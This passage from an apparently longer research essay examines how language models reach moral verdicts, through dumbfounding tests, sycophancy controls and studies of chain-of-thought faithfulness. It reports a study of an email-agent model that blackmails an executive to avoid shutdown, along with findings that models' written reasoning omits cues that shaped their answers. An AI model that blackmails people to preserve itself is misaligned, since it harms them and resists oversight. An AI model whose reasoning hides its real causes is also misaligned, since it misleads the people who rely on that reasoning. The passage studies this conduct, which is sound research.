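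New reasons take the most work to test, because adding facts to the scenario cannot remove an objection based on a moral principle. If the model says that cutting up a pet's body is disrespectful, the experimenter could ask in a separate conversation about a family who donate their dog's body to a veterinary school for dissection. If the model approves, cutting up the body cannot be its whole objection. This test borrows the idea behind McHugh and colleagues' boxing question but uses a closer comparison. The experimenter should code bare statements such as "it's just wrong to eat a pet" separately, because McHugh and colleagues counted them as dumbfounding in 2017, while Royzman and colleagues regard them as appeals to a norm.

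Royzman and colleagues waited weeks between surveys so that participants' earlier answers would not influence later ones. This delay is unnecessary with a model, because the experimenter can ask each question in a new conversation that contains none of the earlier answers.

The first question would need to be asked in two ways, as "Was it OK?" and as "Was it wrong?". Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that models answer "no" more often than "yes" even when this is illogical. Models would therefore condemn too often when asked "Was it OK?" and too rarely when asked "Was it wrong?".

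No published study appears to have run a test like this on a language model. Anyone who does could also compare a model's answers with thinking mode on and off. Buzelin and colleagues compared fast and reasoned answers on dilemmas that included taboos, and found that models without reasoning agreed more closely with human intuitions. A model that reasons first might therefore never condemn the family. Or it might condemn them just as often but give more reasons, as we would expect from Haidt's account of reasoning.

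### Other reasons to hold firm or give way

A model that drops its verdict under questioning may only be agreeing with the user. Chatbots tend to do this, and in this test the user disagrees repeatedly. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their justifications to who they think the user is. The same tendency to agree could also lead a model to admit that it has no reason for its verdict, because "you're right, I have no good reason" is a polite reply. The students who dropped good reasons under questioning seem to have done something similar.

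As a control, the user could object the same number of times without giving any argument. In another control, the user could offer bad rebuttals about an act that really is wrong, such as poisoning a neighbour's dog to eat it. If the model gave way just as often in these conversations, its retreat in the harmless dog case would be weak evidence about its reasons. The experimenter could also change who tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the point of view of Reddit posts but kept the underlying conflict the same, and a model might likewise be gentler with someone who writes "we ate our dog" than with someone describing a neighbour.

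Trained caution could instead make a model hold firm. Developers teach chatbots to be careful about sexual topics, so a model may well have a fixed response to incest that no argument will change. *Token and Taboo*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the broader worry that training models to be "harmless" relative to current norms may make them worse at questioning those norms. If the caution is specifically about sex, a model should be much less likely to change its answer about the siblings than about the dog. GPT-5's behaviour does not fit a general caution about taboos very well, since such caution ought to have made it refuse to help.

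All four outcomes in the test could also come from memory, because a model's training data may include discussions of the stories. Julie and Mark appear in decades of papers, lectures and textbooks, often next to the line "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." A model that produces this line might be repeating a typical participant's answer. One that finds nothing wrong might be repeating the lesson that philosophy students take from the case, and one that doubts the siblings' happy ending might be repeating Royzman and colleagues.

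New stories would help test both caution and recall as explanations. In one, a woman's will might ask her husband to carve a soup spoon from a bone in her leg, and he does so and uses it every day. The story breaks a taboo about the dead, has nothing to do with sex and is not part of the dumbfounding literature. An experimenter could compare it with a new story about a sexual taboo and with the two published stories, one about Julie and Mark and the other about the dog. If a model defended its verdict on Julie and Mark to the end but quickly abandoned its verdict on the new sexual story, recall would be a better explanation than caution. If it defended its verdicts on both sexual stories but abandoned those on the dog and the spoon, caution would be the better explanation.

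## Does the written reasoning produce the verdict or justify it afterwards?

Suppose a model writes three paragraphs about the footbridge case and concludes that pushing the man is wrong. If the paragraphs led it to that conclusion, it deliberated in a meaningful sense. But if the verdict was settled before the first word, the paragraphs only justify it, as Haidt thinks most human moral arguments do. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning and the earlier verdict the pre-committed answer.

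The claim that a chain of thought explains a verdict could mean that writing the text changed the verdict, that the text states the verdict's real causes, or only that the text supports the verdict. For example, a user might mention being in favour of pushing the man off the footbridge to save five people. The model writes about the five lives and answers Yes, although it would have answered No without writing anything. The text supports the verdict and also changed it. But if the model wrote about the five lives only because of the user's remark, the text leaves out a real cause, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model answered Yes only because of the number of lives.

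Researchers call a chain faithful if it states the real causes of the answer. As the example shows, a chain can change a verdict without being faithful. Nearly any fluent chain will support its verdict, so this support is weak evidence that the chain affected the verdict or that it is faithful.

### Looking for the verdict before the reasoning

The most direct test is to interrupt the chain after each step and make the model give a verdict, as Yuan and colleagues did with honesty. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), which builds on 2023 work by Lanham and colleagues, also takes a verdict before the first step. If a four-step chain gives the verdicts No, No, Yes, Yes, Yes, the change happened during the second step, so the third and fourth steps did not produce the final verdict, though they may have kept it at Yes.

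A series of verdicts that never changes is harder to interpret. A model might reach the same verdict with and without written reasoning, just as a person might guess a sum correctly and then work it out on paper. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers mostly stayed the same with and without reasoning when the model's initial belief was strong, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when that belief was weak. An unchanged answer is therefore a poor sign of unfaithful reasoning. A model that answers directly may also have reasoned, since recent models can do a good deal of work without writing it down.

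Researchers can also look for the decision in a model's activations. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied models deciding whether to call a software tool. A linear probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, the models' behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The chain of thought then often justified the new decision.

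*Why2Speak* (2026) found the reverse in a model that chooses between acting and abstaining. The model's decision became readable only late in its reasoning, typically after the halfway point. *Why2Speak* also warns that a probe applied at the end of a chain may only be detecting what the model has already written. Neither study used moral questions, but their results together suggest that when a model decides depends on the task.

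### Changing the reasoning

Another approach is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the verdict changes. Experimenters can cut it short, replace it with filler of the same length, or insert an argument for the other side. Reblitz-Richardson compared moral reasoning with restatement, which served as filler, and found that the content of the text mattered.

*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, had experts write essays of about 500 words for each side of 30 dilemmas. Three reasoning-trained models first reasoned about each dilemma and chose an action. The study then replaced each model's reasoning with an essay that either agreed with its choice or opposed it.

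| Share of choices that changed | Essay agrees | Essay opposes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.6% | 92.3% |
| Third model (named inconsistently in the paper) | 1.3% | 84.0% |

The experiment shows that text put in place of a model's reasoning can determine its choice, so the models' verdicts were open to change. It does not show that a model's own text states the causes of its choice, so the paper's conclusion that chains of thought are probably faithful in moral settings does not follow. Each essay also argued for a set conclusion, so a model could have adopted the conclusion and ignored the argument. A useful control would be a text that states the opposite verdict without giving reasons.

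### Removing a stated reason

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether particular reasons in a model's chain of thought affect its decision. In their scenario, a model working as an email agent can blackmail an executive over an affair to avoid being shut down. Some chains of thought include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take to be the motive.

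To find out, the researchers deleted each such sentence and had the model write the rest of the chain again 100 times. Models often repeat a deleted idea later, so the researchers kept deleting it until it no longer appeared, then compared the outcomes with and without it. They tested 20 chains that had ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models.

Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four deletions, and removing them hardly affected the outcome. The difference, measured as KL divergence, was 0.001 to 0.003. If the probability of blackmail were about 50%, that would shift it by two to four percentage points. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements are closer to rationalisations than to causes.

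Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect, which is not very surprising because a sentence proposing to threaten Kyle by email comes close to announcing the decision. The self-preservation result is more informative because it shows that a chain of thought can contain a clear, plausible and consistent reason that has almost no effect on the decision.

Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting a single sentence, for instance one expressing doubt or an ethical concern. Handwritten sentences had little effect. Sentences that the model itself had produced at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. Apparently a model can still reason its way to the same outcome after one sentence it didn't write. The *MoReBench* essays may have been so effective because they replaced the whole chain of reasoning, which gave the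 model no chance to do this.

### Planting a cue

None of these tests can reveal a cause that is missing from the written reasoning. To find such causes, researchers plant a cue that sways the answer and check whether it appears in the reasoning. In a well-known version, introduced in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions with the options reordered so that the correct answer always had the same letter. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option with that letter on a new question, but never mentioned the reordering in their reasoning.

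Reasoning-trained models do not reliably pass the test either. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that when such models rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time, although other studies found them more faithful than ordinary models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, it might correctly report the steps that led to the answer and omit only what prompted them.

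An experiment by Macar and colleagues shows how a hint could influence a model's answer through its written reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. They gave a model factual questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 chains of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt that contained no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible.

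An invented example shows how to measure this. Suppose a model approves of the push 20% of the time, but 50% of the time when the user mentions favouring it. If the reasoning it writes after that remark produces 44% approval when moved into a prompt without the remark, then 24 points of the remark's 30-point effect passed through the reasoning. The reasoning would have influenced the verdict, but it would still be unfaithful if it never mentioned the user's opinion.

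### Planted cues in moral choices

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested how cues in a prompt affect a model's choice of whom to save. Five models chose between two groups of one to ten people, and the groups differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness. The prompt sometimes included a cue in favour of one group, such as a user's preference, a survey result or three examples in which that group was saved despite being smaller. On average, a cue changed how often a model chose a group by 15 percentage points, compared with about one point when the test was repeated without a cue.

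Some cues backfired, making the model favour the other group. The researchers asked two models, with reasoning off, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence their choice and whether it had done so. In conditions where a cue had significantly backfired, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice in 78% of trials.

Many of these denials may be true, although Blandfort and colleagues treat them as inconsistent with the models' behaviour. In one of GPT-5.2's largest backfires, the share of choices in favour of old people fell from 42% to 26% when the user wanted to save them. A cue could produce that fall by changing 16 choices in 100, and a model that reported accurately on each choice would then deny any influence on the other 84. In one of the printed denials, GPT-5.2 explains that it saved three people instead of two. When there was no cue, it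 nearly always saved the larger group in choices about age, so it would almost certainly have made the same choice without one.

For models with reasoning on, the written reasoning only partly matched the cue's effect on the verdict. Effects were larger when the reasoning openly accepted the cue, and the median effect was zero when the reasoning rejected it. But in some individual comparisons, a cue had a strong effect even though the reasoning never mentioned it. Each comparison used about eight answers with the cue and eight without, so part of this is noise.

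When a cue led models to save the smaller group, their reasoning usually cited the cue. For instance, after seeing examples that favoured rich people, DeepSeek V3.2 inferred that the task gave priority to rich people and chose accordingly. Turpin and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because a preference for rich people is easier to notice than a pattern in the order of the options.

Reasoning also weakened the effect of social pressure, such as appeals to the user's wishes and feelings, by about 65% on average, but it more than tripled the effect of the examples. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026), by contrast, found that brief reasoning made models more likely to follow an expert's or a majority's opinion. That study tested older and mostly smaller models, and its nudges gave no argument for the opinion. Written reasoning can evidently either counteract an outside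 influence or pass it on to the verdict.

The written reasoning sometimes contradicts the verdict. Blandfort and colleagues examined reasoning chains that ended in saving a clearly smaller group when there was no cue. In 11.4% of them, the main stated reason was to save more lives. Nearly all of these came from DeepSeek V3.2, which seems to have mixed up the two options. The reasoning might have influenced those choices if the model had kept track of which letter stood for which group.

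Explanations given after a verdict are even weaker evidence of how the model reached it. In one Reddit post used by Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea. Three of four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. In their explanations, these models called him "paternalistic" or "judgmental and unsupportive" for how he had treated her, although that was the same in both versions. His change in tone may be a fair reason to judge him differently, but it does not appear in the quoted explanations. This fits Samway and colleagues' finding that reasons given before a decision track it better than reasons given afterwards.

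### Second thoughts in the text

Some chains contain visible reconsideration, such as "but wait" followed by an objection. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found it in 46% of 9,831 chains from three reasoning models. On posts where it appeared under all three prompt formats, verdicts agreed across the formats 38% of the time, compared with 76% on posts where it never appeared. QwQ-32B reconsidered most often and had the least stable verdicts, and they call its reasoning performative.

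It may be unfair to call the models' reconsideration only for show. When one model reconsidered a post, the others usually did too, so reconsidering seems to be a response to difficult cases, where verdicts would be less stable anyway. Real reconsideration should also change some verdicts. To establish that it was only for show, the researchers would have to remove it and find that the verdicts stayed the same.

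### The language of moral principle

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026) addresses this question by examining the kind of reasons models give. It presented 13 models with six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma, in which a man could steal a drug to save his wife. Another model then classified more than 600 responses by Kohlberg's six stages of moral development.

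| Stage | Typical reason | Models' responses | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Law and social order | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Social contracts and rights | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Universal principles | 31% | 5% |

The average stage barely varied between dilemmas, from 5.28 for stealing food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it from 5.20 to 5.48, and asking the model to answer as a moral philosopher raised it to 5.61, but these differences were not statistically significant. The mismatch between Stage 5 or 6 reasons and Stage 3 or 4 choices, which the paper calls moral decoupling, was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. The paper concludes that models show "moral ventriloquism", meaning that they have learned the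 language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it.

The evidence that models favour this language is good, and three different judge models gave similar average scores. The size of the gap between models and people is less certain, because the human baseline comes partly from the Moral Machine study, which recorded people's choices but not their reasons. The paper also acknowledges that its explanation may be circular, because developers train models to appeal to rights and principles, and Kohlberg's scale scores such appeals highest.

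A deeper problem with the decoupling result is that Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, not their choices. A person at any stage can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it, so a "Stage 4 choice" is a doubtful category, and a mismatch between the stage of a reason and the stage of a choice may not be incoherent. Reasons and choices were also fairly closely associated across all the models, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

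Reasoning written in uniform language can still affect the verdict. Judges write their opinions in much the same legal style whatever the case, and their arguments can still decide the outcome. Two models reasoning at the same stage could both appeal to rights in the footbridge case, one to the man's right not to be used and the other to the five people's right to be rescued, and reach opposite verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B had one of the largest gaps between reasons and choices in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, but in the *MoReBench* experiment an opposing essay changed about four-fifths of its choices.

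*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* never altered a model's reasoning, and it says that its explanation would need evidence from inside the models. An experimenter could get closer to an answer by rewriting a chain of reasoning in plainer language while keeping its considerations and, separately, removing the considerations while keeping the elevated language. If only the second change affected the verdict, the verdict would depend on the considerations rather than the elevated language.

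### People also supply reasons afterwards

If Haidt is right, unfaithful reasoning would not by itself make models unlike people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that people followed ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma as readily without an argument as with one. This gives Haidt's account some support, because it suggests that people adopted the verdict and then justified it to themselves. But they might also have thought of the argument unaided, in which case including it would have added little.

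The two-response experiments by Bago and De Neys are the human equivalent of reading a model's answer before it reasons. In those experiments, as in Madur's comparison of thinking modes, most verdicts came before the deliberation that was supposed to produce them.

Models may still be unfaithful in ways that people are not. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that wrongly calculated the side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. A person who did this on paper would probably have noticed the mistake and left it uncorrected, but nothing in the model's text indicates that it did notice. Yuan and colleagues found that chains ending in deception often looked like chains ending in honesty, but a human adviser might also hide an unflattering recommendation behind a balanced discussion.

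A model's reasons are much easier to test than a person's. An experimenter can delete one reason from a model's chain of thought and have the model continue from the rest a hundred times, each time without any memory of earlier attempts. Nobody can do that with a person who has just explained a moral judgment, so evidence that a person's stated reasons had no effect is usually indirect. If researchers find more unfaithful reasoning in models than in people, part of the difference may come from having better tools for finding it in models.
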